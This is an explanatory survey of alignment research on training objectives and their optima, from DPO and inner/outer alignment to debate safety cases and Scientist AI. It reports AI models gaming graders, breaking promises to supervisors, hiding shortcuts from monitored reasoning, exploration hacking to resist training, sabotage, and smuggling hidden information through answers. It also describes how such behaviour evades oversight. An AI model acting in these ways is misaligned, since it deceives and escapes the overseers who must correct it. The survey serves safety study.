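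Stopping early also requires a way to choose when to stop. In Barla and colleagues' experiments, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose over the first few passes and then dropped sharply. Stopping at the lowest loss on held-out comparisons did not select the best available model. Fisch and colleagues also point out that the preferred answer loses probability fastest when the two answers are similar. Stopping early enough to protect those pairs can leave others undertrained.

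Early stopping works by keeping the model away from the global minima, but the second premise requires training to approach them. A developer who relies on early stopping therefore can't also cite Rafailov and colleagues' result about the optimum as evidence that the trained model is good. That evidence has to come from the model's answers, because the DPO loss can keep falling while the answers get worse.

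## The claim that a loss function is aligned at its optimum

The DPO loss has global minima that nobody wants, so it fails the first premise of the argument from global minima. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, turned that premise into a general test for losses. He calls a loss outer aligned at optimum if every model that performs optimally on it is at least trying to do what people want, even if it makes mistakes in the attempt.

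Hubinger accepts that practical training never reaches a perfect loss. The optimum still matters because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimize it hard. A loss that produces well-behaved models today may produce worse ones when better methods push it lower. Hubinger thinks this is less likely if the models at the optimum are good, though training can still go wrong before it reaches the optimum.

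### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" for models that are themselves optimizers, meaning that they search through possible actions or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside them. This objective is distinct from the training objective, which is the loss or reward used to select the model. Outer alignment means matching the training objective to what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means matching the model's own objective to the training objective.

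In one example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that heads for anything red earns the same reward in every training maze as one that heads for doors. If later mazes have blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent that seeks red will still navigate skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

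Hubinger and colleagues would call this a failure of inner alignment, because the reward matches the intention but the agent's objective does not match the reward. Under the "at optimum" definition, the diagnosis depends on which mazes count. If an optimal model is one that does best in the training mazes, the red-seeking agent is optimal, so the reward is not outer aligned at optimum. If an optimal model must do best in every maze it will encounter, the agent is not optimal, and the fault is that training failed to find the optimum.

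Hardly any loss function could be aligned at its optimum on the first reading, because a model's answers to inputs outside the training data do not affect its loss. Hubinger chose the second reading, in a footnote that the post *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* quotes. On this reading, an optimal model has the lowest possible loss on all the data it ever encounters, including in deployment. A loss function can then meet the definition more easily, but it is much harder to be confident that training will bring a model close to the optimum, because the model must now also be right on unfamiliar inputs.

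### Twins with the same outputs

One objection is that no loss that depends only on a model's outputs can be aligned at its optimum, whichever data it is computed on. For any optimal model M, there is another model, M′, that gives the same output for every input but first hacks the operating system it runs on. M′ has the same loss as M, so it is also optimal, but it is plainly not doing what people want. The objection does not apply to losses that also depend on something besides the outputs, such as a regularization term.

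Hubinger replied that a model's output should include every channel through which the model can affect the world. The twins then have different outputs, but a loss can still be aligned at its optimum only if its value depends on that difference, and log loss on the next token does not.

A stronger reply is to restrict the hypothesis class. Hubinger agreed that, strictly, the definition should refer to some class of models, and that the class of all functions is too large. A transformer's forward pass is fixed arithmetic, and no choice of weights adds an instruction to open a file. If the model can use tools, its tool calls are outputs that a loss can score. Only a flaw in the hardware or software would let it affect the computer in some other way. But this reply does not cover harm in the computation itself, such as the "mind crimes" the objection also mentions. For example, some setting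 of a very large network's weights might simulate a mind that suffers while producing the same text.

### Ideal prediction and the universal prior

Hubinger (2020) judged in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that imitative amplification is probably outer aligned. This proposal trains a model to imitate a person who can consult the model. At the optimum, the model behaves like a tree of people consulting one another, which researchers can at least reason about. Hubinger judged two other proposals probably misaligned at optimum because they rely on prediction. One trains a predictor so that people can study what it has learned, and the other trains a system to answer questions in science and engineering.

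The worry is about ideal prediction, which Hubinger took to be something like Bayesian inference from a universal prior. This prior assigns a starting weight to every computer program that outputs predictions, and halves the weight for each extra bit of program length. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of the short programs may simulate whole worlds with intelligent inhabitants. Those inhabitants could work out that somebody is using the prior to make decisions. They could then predict accurately for a long time before distorting a prediction that matters. A prior with this problem is called malign.

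Suppose a malign program is 10 bits shorter than an honest one, so it starts with 1,024 times the weight. Data doesn't change that ratio as long as both predict correctly. When they first disagree, the mixture of the two gives the true outcome a probability of only 1 in 1,025. The loss on that prediction is about 6.9 nats, and observing the outcome eliminates the malign program. Averaged over a million predictions, that loss is about seven millionths of a nat, so the average loss can be low despite this error, as it was despite the forecaster's mistake in a rare third context.

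*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* disputes Hubinger's classification. Imitating a person amounts to predicting what the person will do and then doing it, so if prediction is misaligned at optimum, imitative amplification is too. The post also denies that Bayesian inference from an arbitrary universal prior is optimal. Different priors give different predictions, and the best prior for the data the model actually encounters would not give predictions that sacrifice accuracy to gain power. In the example above, using the honest program alone would have reduced the loss by 6.9 nats. A model that answers every science question correctly cannot use its answers to pursue another aim.

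On this view, the malign prior is a problem of inner alignment. The learning method favours a model that fits the training data and then fails in deployment, much as it might favour the red-seeking agent. A commenter objected that *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* merely changes the definition, and its author replied that Hubinger's footnote already implies the result. The reply is right about the footnote, but calling the problem inner alignment does not reduce the danger. The post acknowledges that a malign predictor can do well on both training and validation data, so neither would reveal that it is suboptimal.

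### What counts as a right answer in deployment

Some predictive losses fail the test even on the second reading, because a prediction can change the outcome when people act on it. Suppose a model forecasts the probability that a bank will fail, and depositors read the forecast. If the forecast is 10 percent, they stay calm and the bank fails 10 percent of the time. If it is 99 percent, they withdraw their money and the bank fails 99 percent of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but the first has an expected log loss of 0.325 nats and the second 0.056. The optimal model therefore predicts 99 percent, which makes the bank very likely to fail.

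To determine which model is optimal, one also needs correct answers for the inputs the model receives after training. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* distinguishes four cases.

| What determines the right answer | Example | Optimal performance in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| A program | Winning at chess | Unambiguous |
| Later events | Predicting what a camera will record | Defined by what happens, which the prediction may affect |
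| A human labeller | Imitating a person | What the labeller would have answered |
| Nothing beyond a body of existing data | GPT-3 learning from internet text | Requires a distribution over all possible prompts |

The last and hardest case is the pretraining of language models. A prompt that begins with somebody's name is evidence about who is writing and in what circumstances, so the right continuation depends on which situations could have produced the prompt. The available text is tiny compared with all the prompts users could write.

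The post considers several ways to define the missing distribution. One is to use a universal prior conditioned on the training data, but this would make the malign prior part of the definition of a right answer, and almost nothing would then pass the test. Another is to ask how humans would generalize if they became very good at predicting the text, but the definition is supposed to apply to models far better than any human. The author prefers to imagine all the ways history could have unfolded, given quantum randomness, since, say, the creation of the internet. The distribution then consists of the texts that researchers left out of training in the histories that produced the same training data.

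The author calls this definition contrived, and it has odd cases. For example, a prompt containing the correct factors of RSA-2048, which nobody is known to have factored, would almost never occur in ordinary histories, so the optimal continuation would depend on the strange histories that do contain it. A proof that the pretraining loss is aligned at its optimum would first have to settle on such a distribution.

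### Losses as tools for shaping a model

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, rejects the plan of finding a loss with a good optimum and then building a model that pursues it. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* compares a loss to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue it carves. Turner argues that a loss likewise does not have to express the goal developers want the model to have. It only has to change the model's computations in the right way.

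The standard policy-gradient method of reinforcement learning (RL) shows what this means. When a model takes an action a and receives a reward R, the method changes the weights in proportion to

R · ∇ ln π(a),

where π(a) is the probability that the model gave to that action. The reward scales an update that makes the action more likely. Actions the model never tries contribute nothing, however much reward they would have earned.

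An optimum can be a poor guide to the trained model. Suppose an ordinary solution earns a reward of 1, and an exploit that deceives the grader earns 10. The optimal model always uses the exploit. But if the starting model tries the exploit only once in a billion attempts, there is about a 0.1 percent chance that it appears in a million attempts during training. Training will almost certainly produce a model that gives the ordinary solution.

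Turner also argues that success at the two-step plan would be dangerous. An agent that cares only about a grader's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce does not care about diamonds, and it has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates. Turner is 95 percent confident that such plans exist for any grader of a real-world task. The developers would then have built a very capable adversary that their grader has to withstand. Turner would rather train the agent to care about diamonds directly, and points out that people do not acquire their values by learning to maximize a flawless measure of them.

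If Turner is right, a good optimum is neither necessary nor sufficient, but we would still need to show which computations a given loss will produce. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* describes the lack of any formal connection between the training objective and the model's own objective as the whole point of the inner alignment problem. Turner's argument gives reasons to expect some outcomes over others, but it doesn't replace the guarantee that the optimum was supposed to provide. Turner also predicts that agents will probably not primarily optimize their own reward, and researchers have since begun to test how far trained models optimize theirs.

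### Models that follow the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied models from different stages of one RL run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader (the automated process that scores it) will reward.

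To measure this, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Stage of the RL run | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
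|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The influence of the grader's supposed preferences also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations during the run, though the size of the change varied. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers. The effect is not unique to o3, since *Why do models task game* reports that beliefs about oversight and about the grader's ability influence whether DeepSeek v4 Pro exploits loopholes in its tasks.

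If the grader rewards the intended behaviour throughout training, a model that does what its developers intend and one that does whatever the grader rewards get the same score. Both are optimal, so the reward fails Hubinger's test on the training data. A few mazes with blue doors would expose the red-seeking agent, but Højmark and colleagues point out that adding environments may not expose a reward-seeking model, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader scores well in all of them. It even scores higher than the intended model in environments where the grader makes mistakes.

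The o3 models are stages of an unfinished training run, so the experiment does not show what the optimum of that run would be, or whether more training would have continued the trend. Both sets of documents also made the early model break its promise much less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty, so the gap between the two copies is more informative than either rate alone. The results count against Turner's forecast, but not decisively, since a model can follow the grader in these tests without primarily optimizing reward. They are compatible with the claim that rewards shape computations, because computations that track the grader are among those a reward can strengthen.

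### Why general strategies spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

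A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training takes 1,000 steps, divided equally among ten environments, and each step multiplies the odds of any strategy that succeeds in that environment, relative to strategies that fail, by 1.01. A strategy that works in only one environment benefits from 100 steps, and its odds grow by a factor of 2.7. A strategy that works everywhere benefits from all 1,000, and its odds grow by a factor of about 21,000. It can therefore overtake a specialized strategy that was up to 7,700 times as common at the start. With 100 environments and the same number of steps, that limit rises to about 19,000.

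*Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a toy model. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at first, enough variety in training can make it dominant by the end.

In the calculation, the general and specialized strategies earn the same reward wherever they both work. Making training more varied therefore changes which model training selects, but not which models are optimal. A loss with a better optimum would not address this pressure unless it also gave the general strategy a lower score. The calculation leaves out that updates shrink once a model succeeds almost every time, which can preserve the strategies that were common at the start. The framework is also a theory of how traits spread during RL, so its prediction about variety doesn't establish that variety caused the rise in the o3 run.

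The starting model matters here, as it did for image classifiers. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training mainly reinforces what the model already tends to do. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* traces most of the safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) rather than later stages such as RL. The team does not extend this finding to other model families and expects that it may change. For models like these, the optimum of the RL objective may be a poor guide to how safely the model behaves. However, the o3 results suggest that heavy RL without safety training can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

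### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally extended to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that over the run, shortcut-related terms became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features that Google associates with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

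The 61 percent refers to vocabulary, and the number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed probably fell by much less. If shortcuts rose by 26 percent overall, then for every 100 at the start, of which the model mentioned 89, there were 126 at the end, of which it mentioned 80. Openly discussed shortcuts would have fallen by about 10 percent, while unmentioned ones would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

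This objective has a bad optimum. Suppose a shortcut earns an extra reward r, and the model receives a penalty c if its reasoning reveals the shortcut. An honest solution earns nothing extra, a revealed shortcut earns r − c, and a hidden one earns r. The hidden shortcut is best for every positive r, however large the penalty is.

Training moved the model only part of the way in this direction, and at the end it still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The optimum therefore predicted the direction of change even though the model never reached it. Turner's general argument might give reason to doubt that an unreached optimum could do this. In the earlier example, the exploit was too rare for training to find,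 but this model was already taking silent shortcuts when the run began.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the figures may not hold for larger runs. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

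## Debate training: a safety case that rests on reaching equilibrium

Training rewards based on human judgement are unreliable when people do not fully understand the work they are judging. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, tries to address this by having two AI models argue in front of a judge. One model defends an answer and the other attacks it. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. For example, a model attacking a long program might point to one function that returns the wrong value, so the judge has to check only that function.

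### From a minimum to an equilibrium

Neither debater has a fixed loss to minimize, because an argument's score depends on the opponent's reply. In a game, the counterpart of a global minimum is an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither model could raise its average reward by changing only its own policy. In an approximate equilibrium, such a change could raise that reward at most slightly.

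Gradient descent can miss an equilibrium even in a very simple game. Suppose one player chooses x to make the product xy small, and the other chooses y to make it large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, the squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

so they circle the equilibrium and move away from it. With η = 0.1, they are about 12 times as far away after 500 steps. Each player's own loss is convex, but the guarantee that convexity gives for a single loss does not carry over to the game.

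### A safety case in four claims

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline an argument that an AI agent doing AI research inside a company would be safe. Most of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, then the developers reset the data centre. The main danger in the sketch is sabotage, such as faked results. Debate training is supposed to make the agent honest, which here means only that its answers are correct.

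| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium | Rewards have levelled off, and the model is not avoiding better strategies | No known way to establish that it is not avoiding them |
| At such an equilibrium, the system errs in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | A proof about the rules of the debate, and tests of the judges | Fragile arguments and systematic errors by judges |
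| In deployment, the error rate does not drift past ε, which is slightly larger than ε′ | Continued training on deployment answers | Errors that debate does not catch |
| The setting tolerates an error rate of ε | Analysis of how much harm a few bad actions could do | Errors that work together |

Buhl and colleagues call this kind of argument an asymptotic guarantee, meaning that sufficiently good performance in training implies the desired property. They do not think anyone can currently make a strong argument from their sketch, which they wrote partly to identify the missing pieces. UK AISI's alignment team likewise describes the field in its research agenda as "currently far from" safety cases of this type.

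### Arguments that nobody can refute

The sketch argues that an equilibrium is honest by comparing debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every branch. Nobody could run this procedure in practice. A debate follows a single branch, much as a game of Go follows one path through all the possible moves, and the result is evidence about the whole tree if both sides play well. The argument then requires that debate give nearly the same answers as the full procedure, and that the full procedure give true answers.

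Debate can fail to expose a false claim when the argument for it is obfuscated, meaning that both debaters know it has a flaw but neither can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two primes of about 300 digits each that neither debater knows. She divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob can use a fast test to show that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, so he has to guess which range to challenge. If he guesses wrong, everything Alice says after that is true. If each round narrows the range tenfold, Bob needs about 300 correct guesses in a row to expose the error.

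*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that this tactic loses. Alice, the prover, still divides the claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to give probabilities for them. Alice then picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Alice earns a reward when Bob's probabilities are inconsistent from one round to the next, but only if she predicted the direction of the inconsistency. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's next estimate.

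In the example, Bob can answer that the number is almost certainly not prime and that each range has a 90 percent chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the range she picks probably contains no factor. Bob's probability is then off by only 0.1, and Alice gains little.

### Stable arguments

Under these rules, Bob can also defeat a true but delicate argument by casting a little doubt on many subclaims, so an honest Alice needs a stable argument. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most δ, and the errors combine in the most damaging way. A step is stable with constant s if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most s·δ.

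Suppose the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Overturning it takes errors in a quarter of the supportive studies (a sixth of all the studies). If a random quarter of the supportive studies is always wrong, δ is ¼ and the conclusion is always wrong, so s is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, an error in one of those 50 is enough to overturn the conclusion, so s is 50. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has s = 100.

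When Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects the claim, even if it is true. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this error.

The corrected theorem covers equilibria in which Alice commits to a policy and Bob responds to it. Alice errs on less than a fraction ε′ of questions if neither player could gain as much as

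ε′ / (5 · s^(d + 1))

by changing policy, where d is the depth of the argument. Alice must also have answerable, stable arguments for all but about that same fraction of questions. With s = 4, d = 5 and a target of 1 percent errors, the limit is about half a millionth, on a scale where the last round alone can be worth up to 1. An "approximate" equilibrium thus has to be extremely precise, and noisy rewards could easily hide a gap of that size.

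*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later gave simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random with suitable probabilities. In the drug example, if the conclusion is false, picking a supportive study at random exposes an error at least a quarter of the time. Over five levels the chance is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates are enough to catch a lie with 99 percent probability. With 99 studies at every level, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

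Honesty is also a dominant strategy under these rules, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning policy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be much easier to train, but their evidence is a proof about the game rather than a training run. They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better without assuming something about the structure of human judgement.

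### Whether the judges are right

Even a perfect match with the full procedure would not help if it gave wrong answers. Buhl and colleagues mention truths that people know only from long experience and cannot defend step by step. Such truths may be common in research planning. They also worry about arguments that change a word's meaning between subclaims, which a judge who sees only the last subclaim would miss.

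The sketch assumes that a judge's random errors average out during training and that only systematic ones matter. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* how much damage a few systematic errors could do. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each attempt, k wrong labels cause about k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. In debate, the learner sees only the verdict. For any constant D above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem on which the best learner makes D mistakes with a perfect judge but on the order of D·k mistakes with k wrong verdicts. With D = 20, 100 wrong verdicts in 10,000 debates could cause something like 2,000 wrong answers. This is a worst case in which an adversary chooses the errors, so it does not refute the assumption about random ones.

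People cannot judge every training debate, so developers would probably use an AI model to imitate human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is a warning about this substitution, because an AI judge may not benefit from a debate as a person would. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate improved the judge's accuracy score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and had no effect in the other two. It helped only when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

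### Reaching the equilibrium

Buhl and colleagues divide the claim about training into three parts: models of realistic size can play an approximate equilibrium, training has settled at a local equilibrium, and that local equilibrium is approximately global.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof supports the first part. For any policy of Alice's, Bob has a good enough reply that he can compute with a limited amount of extra work. The limit is loose, since it grows like 2^(3q) with the number of subclaims q, or about a billionfold for ten subclaims. The proof builds Bob's reply by a form of gradient descent that uses the true answers at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure, because finding those answers would take exponential computation. The result therefore resembles the proofs that a small network can compute parity, in that the right function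 is in the class but training may not find it.

Lechner and colleagues criticize earlier work on debate for mostly ignoring this gap. That work usually assumes that the debaters know how the judge decides, but in training they have to learn this from verdicts. In some of the problems Lechner and colleagues study, learning is impossible for two competing debaters, although two cooperating ones make only a fixed number of mistakes. Competition gives debate its honest equilibrium, but in these problems it also prevents the models from learning the right answers.

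Evidence that training has reached equilibrium would be that rewards have stopped rising and the outputs look reasonable. But rewards also level off when a model avoids certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model tries, so the counterargument stays unused and training appears to have converged. The reward may be right (outer alignment) while the model works toward something else (a failure of inner alignment).

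The sketch therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards from strategies they have not tried. Buhl and colleagues say plainly that they do not know how to get such guarantees. They suggest several approaches:

- A separate model could learn to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Developers could take the best of many answers from a model they trust, which gives a lower bound on the reward that training should reach.
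- They could freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Alice was probably playing well already.
- Interpretability methods might distinguish a model that has run out of better strategies from one that avoids them.

A trusted model may be too weak to find the strategies that matter, and the test with a frozen Alice works only if Bob explores fully. One advantage of the approach is that developers do not have to define scheming, only to show that no large reward is left untaken. This helps only if the reward is good, because exploring a bad reward more fully can make a model worse.

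Experiments have begun to show that the concern is realistic. Jang, Falck and colleagues (*Exploration Hacking*, 2026) trained language models to underperform on selected tasks, and some of them kept doing so through further reinforcement learning. Supervised training on good examples quickly restored their performance, but that remedy is harder to use where debate matters most, because nobody has answers known to be good. Since the models were deliberately trained to resist, the experiment doesn't estimate how often ordinary training would produce such behaviour.

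Training could also get stuck in an ordinary bad local minimum. Buhl and colleagues think exploration hacking is the main way to get stuck, but they call this view "mostly a hunch" and have no good evidence against ordinary bad local minima. They note that games simple enough to list every strategy in a table have efficient solutions, but debate between language models is not such a game. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems, includes whether theory could detect that a model is at a local minimum, and whether some learning rate would guarantee that debate training converges to an honest equilibrium.

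### Debate training in practice

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran debate training at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. A single Gemini model learned both to solve the problems and to criticize solutions, while a weaker model judged. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. In the comparison run without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

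| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

To see whether training had settled, Kenton and colleagues matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in the run. Both roles seemed to stop improving by about 40 percent of the way through, with no clear cycling like that in the xy game. This is reasonable evidence of a local equilibrium but weak evidence of a global one, because none of these opponents had trained specifically to beat a frozen solver. Accuracy also levelled off below the level reached by training on correct answers. When given correct labels, the critic learned to recognize wrong solutions accurately, so debate training had not fully drawn out its ability. Training it to convince the judge of the truth was slow, which suggests that the judge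 was part of the obstacle.

The result also depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing at length, and Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to fooling the judge by default, unless developers restrict the players. They cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which critics exploited the judge with false objections. Better play in the unrestricted game did not mean more honest play, so the claim about errors at equilibrium was as much a problem as the claim about reaching it. The experiment used a simple exchange of solution and critique, so it does not test the prover-estimator rules.

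### What a small error rate allows

Once the agent is in use, the sketch has every answer and action go through debate, and the developers retrain the model after every k decisions. This replaces the assumption that deployment resembles training. It works only if the setting is low-stakes, meaning that the agent cannot do serious harm before the next correction. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system is then at most of order

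ρk√T,

where ρ is the most that any single decision can cost, k is the number of decisions between updates, and T is the total number of decisions. The average loss per decision is of order ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows.

Debate is not a perfect objective, however, and its error rate adds a second term:

ρk√T + ρε′T.

Ignoring constants, with k = 10 and ε′ = 0.01, the two terms are equal after a million decisions. After that, the second term dominates, and the average loss per decision stays near ρε′ however long online training continues.

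The bound accounts for the worst possible harm from each error, but an average error rate does not determine which answers are wrong. At an error rate of 1 percent, 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong. If these errors are random, most will probably do little harm. UK AISI warns in its agenda that a sufficiently advanced model might choose which answers to get wrong, and it lists how to restrict what a system can do in the remaining cases as an open problem.

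Suppose sabotaging a paper takes 30 bad actions and each run of the data centre involves 1,000 actions. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 1 percent, a run has 10 on average, and the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. But the same average rate allows 1,000 errors over 100 runs, so a model could commit 30 in each of 33 runs and almost none in the rest. The safety case therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, not just on the average over all runs.

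For this reason, the sketch adds a final check in which a version of the model debates the finished paper n times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had an independent 1 percent chance of passing each debate, three debates would let through one false paper in a million. But debates between copies of the same model in front of the same kind of judge are unlikely to be independent, and an error that none of the debates exposes gets through however large n is.

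### Many equally good answers

A model could also do harm without giving a single wrong answer. Pfau, who co-wrote the sketch, describes this problem in the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. Each piece of research advice may be reasonable on its own while the advice as a whole steers people away from a direction that the model is concealing. The model gives good answers at every global optimum of the reward, but at some optima those answers also serve another aim.

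If each request has eight equally good answers, the choice among them can carry three bits of information. Over 10,000 requests, that is 30,000 bits, enough for a few pages of text. The post *Unexploitable search* proposes making the model choose unpredictably, so that it cannot use this freedom. Rewarding randomness would not be enough, because a model could vary the names in a program and still leave the same weakness in it.

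The post suggests a game instead. Bob secretly picks a rule that flags some answers as bad, and Alice then gives an answer. Alice wins if the rule does not flag her answer. If it does, Bob wins by producing an unflagged answer that scores about as well. With eight equally good answers, if Alice always gave the same one, she would lose every time to a rule that flagged it. If she chooses among all eight with equal probability, a rule that flags one of them catches her only an eighth of the time. With unlimited computing, Alice's equilibrium strategy is to choose among the high-scoring answers with equal probability.

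If every harmful answer also has a harmless neighbour with a similar score, at least half of Alice's answers are then harmless. Half is a modest target, and the post leaves open whether the game works for models with limited compute. A commenter objected that the game could make a well-behaved model worse, because Bob can also flag harmless answers and so push Alice toward harmful ones. The reply was that most of Bob's rules would concern features unrelated to safety, and that it would be hard for a model to pursue one hidden aim consistently across many requests. The commenter preferred to penalize answers that a careful human would be unlikely to give, which requires enough capable humans.

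*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) proves that the same freedom exists inside a debate. In the protocol studied, a debater reports a long series of probabilities, and the judge accepts small inaccuracies. The debater can therefore shift each report slightly without reducing its chance of winning, and the pattern of shifts can reveal information unrelated to the question. The amount of information revealed grows with the square of the shift and can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues reduce the leak by having the opponent check for shifts that persist over many rounds, but this gives the judge extra work and does not rule out other hidden messages.

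## Scientist AI: a predictor whose loss has one intended minimum

When several answers earn the same reward, a model can choose among them to serve some other aim. Scientist AI is a proposed predictor whose loss leaves no such choice, because the best answer to every question is one particular probability. It would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. The proposal comes from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by 2018 Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, who told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts the predictor with current assistants, which companies train to please and which may acquire unintended goals as a result.

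### Facts and claims

A language model learns from text what people would write, including their mistakes and lies. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting the training data to separate facts from claims. Measurements, program outputs and proved theorems go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that somebody said it, with the source and date. For example, the data could truthfully record that the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward appeared on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025, but would not state the claim itself as a fact.

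The claim itself becomes a hypothesis for the predictor to assess. During training, a second model, the Explainer, generates unobserved statements that might explain a record, and these must include the claim. If forty papers report that a drug lowers blood pressure, one possible explanation is that it does, and another is that the manufacturer paid for the studies. The predictor learns to assign each explanation a probability. Bengio and colleagues call the rewriting step contextualization and list requirements for it but do not provide a finished algorithm.

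The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a Bayesian learner holds after seeing the data. The learner scores each theory of how the world works by multiplying its prior probability, which is higher for theories with shorter descriptions, by the probability that the theory assigns to the data. Rescaling the scores to add up to 1 gives the theories' posterior probabilities. A statement's posterior probability is the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by those probabilities.

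### The convergence argument of 2025

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues, 2025) based an earlier version of the proposal on the global minimum of a loss. If three theories have scores in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, their posterior probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because no other numbers both match the ratio and add up to 1. Realistic problems have far too many theories to add up all the scores, so the paper proposes training a neural network with methods such as GFlowNets, which check the network's probabilities against the scores of individual theories. The loss is zero only if the network gives exactly the posterior. A second network learns to answer questions in a similar way, using examples generated from the theories.

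The networks can train on computer-generated examples, so the amount of real data does not limit how closely they can approach the posterior. The paper argues that more computing power makes the answers more trustworthy, and calls this an asymptotic guarantee. It contrasts this with the usual training of language models, in which deceptive behaviour has become more common as computing power has grown.

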